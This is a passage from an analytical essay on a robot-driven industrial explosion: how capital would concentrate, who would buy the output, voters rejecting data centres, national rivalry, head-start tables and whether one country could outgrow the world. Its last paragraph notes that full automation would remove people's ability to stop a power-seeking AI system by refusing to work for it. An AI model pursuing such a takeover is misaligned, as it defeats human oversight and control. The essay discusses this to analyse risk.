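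Thrifty owners would also come to own more of the economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues that once machines replace labour, the people who save most will eventually own almost everything. Today, accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, which limits how far savers can pull ahead. With full automation, that limit disappears. If half the owners save 80% and half save 40%, at emergency utilisation the first group owns about 91% of the capital after ten years. By then the average saving rate has risen from 60% to 76%, although no individual owner's rate has changed.

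### Who would buy it all

A reader of Binder's series objected that companies produce things because someone ultimately wants them. If the economy doubled every month, the reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?"

In the fastest-growing economy, hardly anyone buys cars, because most of the output is equipment for other factories. Another commenter compared it to building ever larger automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the native animals want the product. The comparison shows that growth without consumers is possible, but not that the owners would want it. The commenter answered that owners might be in an arms race or want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, and that such projects have no natural limit. The first reader replied that these are special scenarios rather than a normal extension of today's economy, which seems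 right.

Poverty is a more ordinary source of demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is at least 3.3 doublings, which would take about five and a half years once the economy is doubling every 20 months, the pace Binder gives for owners who reinvest half of output. But these needs become demand only if governments or owners pay for them, because a family with no wages and no shares can't buy a house, however cheaply robots build it.

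The objection is therefore weak for the first three or four doublings, as long as income reaches the people who need things. After that, growth would depend on new luxuries, rivalry or very large projects.

Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the first years of the build-out, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap.

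### Local votes and national rivalry

Something like this has already happened with data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere voters banned data centres or halted planned ones, Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. In total, 77% of voters opposed the industry, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people on the doorstep kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control to the complaints.

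The opposition has also reached state politics. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the governor-elect of Texas had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's senator-elect wants to end a data-centre sales tax exemption that may cost $3.3 billion.

An industrial explosion would also need mines, steelworks and power lines, and most of these are no more pleasant to live near than a data centre. But these votes took place in about 40 towns, probably the ones where people felt most strongly, and we can't tell from them whether the developers simply built elsewhere.

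Binder thinks they would reinvest. He argues that if one state regulates the robots away, the build-out will move to a neighboring one. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. If both agree to stop, they will still have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and the temptation to build them will remain.

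Fast growth strengthens this argument because it lets capital move quickly. Trammell points out that an investor can escape a tax by putting all new investment abroad, without moving existing factories. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and all new investment goes to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. If it earns 59%, this takes eight months.

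The argument applies better to countries than to towns. A town that refuses a data centre gives up some tax revenue but keeps its electricity bills down, and a neighbouring town that accepts one won't use it as a threat. A country that refuses robots might face a rival with several times its capacity to make weapons. Local opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence about what national governments would do once they saw a rival pulling ahead.

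Binder's claim that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" is too strong for the early years. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, so a few governments could hold back much of the world if they agreed. Existing export controls are meant to keep rivals behind rather than to slow everyone down. Rules that only delay construction would have less effect, because growth in Binder's model stays fast even when projects take years.

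### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every year, a country that starts growing two years before an equally large rival has four times the rival's output when the rival starts. The ratio then stays at four as long as both grow at the same rate. The value of a lead depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | One-year lead | Two-year lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
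| 4.3 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.2 years | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |

The top row is roughly the pace of the first doubling, while an economy is still shifting towards heavy industry. A two-year lead would be worth little at that stage, and a rival would have time to react. Even if its industry doubled every year, a country that started with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the whole two-year lead just to draw level.

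Binder expects the leader to make more of every kind of weapon than its rivals, from artillery shells to drones, without needing workers. A country with few people could then be a great military power.

The notes for Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill go further and suggest that twice a rival's GDP "could mean 30 years of tech advantage". This claim requires research to speed up along with production. Economies have recently taken about 30 years to double, and technology advanced during that time, but an economy that doubles by copying existing factories makes twice as many shells without making them better.

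### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. At a constant growth rate, it couldn't, because every country's share would stay the same. Davidson's argument needs growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He uses this equation:

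Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. If a country with 60% of world output starts at 60% growth a year, and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, starts at 40%, the country's share is 69% after one year, 86% after 18 months and 92% after 19 months. Soon after that the equation gives infinite output, so only the direction of the result is meaningful.

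Since the larger bloc wins, the starting share has to be above 50%. The United States has about 25%, and if everyone else traded freely they would outgrow it. Davidson sees two ways over the threshold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Or a lead in AI could raise one country's share, as the industrial revolution raised Britain's about eightfold. He reckons that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. (The figure makes sense if the ratio to the rest of the world rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

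A country could also catch up with the rest of the world by saving more, even without accelerating growth or a large starting share. If a country with 10% of world output saved 80% while everyone else saved 40%, it would match the rest of the world combined in a little over nine years at emergency utilisation. This would happen only if the others didn't save more in response.

**Trade.** No country makes everything an industrial economy needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose output doubled every year would recover in 19 months, a delay that could seem minor compared with lasting dominance. But it can grow that fast only if it already makes every essential part. If it first has to work out how to build the machines that print advanced chips, recovery could take far longer. Davidson thinks a gradual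 separation is more plausible.

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world is that others would copy or steal its technology. The leader has to invent new technology, while rivals can copy it, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could still outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

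In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argued that spying would become much harder once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else. Such secrecy is plausible for software and for designs that never leave the data centre, but it doesn't protect a machine once it has been sold.

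The commenter's scenario also requires that nobody attacks the country or imposes a strong embargo, and Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. This is a large omission, because a rival that expected to fall behind permanently would have the most reason to attack early, while the two were still close in strength. Power lines and chip plants are easy to hit, and a country with a tenth of the leader's output can still have nuclear weapons.

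Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed most of the rest could stay ahead after growth on Earth had stopped. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, expanding into space would preserve a lead rather than create one. A podcast from Forethought (2026) suggests that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and discusses whether that could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. It also covers how rivals might respond, including jamming and strikes on launch sites.

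Davidson considers a single company outgrowing the rest of the world unlikely but "strikingly plausible". In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would exceed the rest of the world's in nine months. Overtaking the world would take almost nine years if the capital doubled only once a year, even if nobody else grew, and no company is likely to keep both its monopoly and its government's permission for that long.

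### Who gains compared with a software explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, whoever owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms at the start would win. Forethought expects this to be the United States, and possibly a single company. A full-stack explosion also needs mines, power stations and builders, so power would be less concentrated. Forethought thinks such an explosion would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

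China already buys the most industrial robots, and it may also be able to grow faster than the United States. Binder found no reliable Chinese data, but in a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* he told a reader that he would expect somewhat faster growth in China. Chinese industry uses more labour for each unit of equipment, which becomes an advantage when robots supply the labour cheaply. A country that wasn't first to AGI could therefore still take the industrial lead, provided it could get AI good enough to run its factories.

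Poor countries may do badly. They have grown quickly by importing equipment for underused workers, and Trammell expects this catch-up growth to slow or end when workers no longer matter. Oil and minerals would help some of these countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

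Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries might generally be better able to expand industry fast. A government that doesn't hold local votes can build power stations where it likes and hold down consumption to raise the saving rate. The UnPopulist's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* disputes an older version of this idea, that dictatorships can override interest groups and push an economy "onto a more efficient growth path".

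Comparing the growth of fast-growing autocracies with that of rich democracies makes autocracy look better than it is. The economist Max Roser points out that these autocracies were catching up from poverty, and any country can grow faster while catching up than a rich one can. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* notes that the richest countries are mostly democracies, and that the exceptions tend to be small and to depend on natural resources.

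These objections are somewhat weaker in an industrial explosion. Countries catch up by building many copies of factories that already work, and Binder's economy grows the same way, at least until its technology starts to improve. But investors who fear that a ruler will seize their factories have a higher ρ and save less. The state can avoid this problem by investing itself, but then its planners have to find out what people want. One listener to Forethought's podcast doubted that even a superintelligent AI could do this well without prices, though the problem would be smaller for steel than for consumer goods. Democracies can also change their rules, and a rival's visible lead would give them a strong reason to do so. An authoritarian advantage is most likely in the first few years, when permits and land determine how soon construction begins.

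### Industry that does not need people

Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", able to ignore its people as some oil-funded rulers do. Von Knebel (2026) similarly argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that the conditions behind modern democracy may not last. Trammell is more hopeful, arguing that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy survives, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work.

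Robotic take-off also matters to AI safety researchers. An AI system that tried to take control from people today would still need them to run power stations, repair machines and make chips. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would need, and for how long. Once machines can sustain their own industry, people could no longer stop such a system by refusing to work for it.
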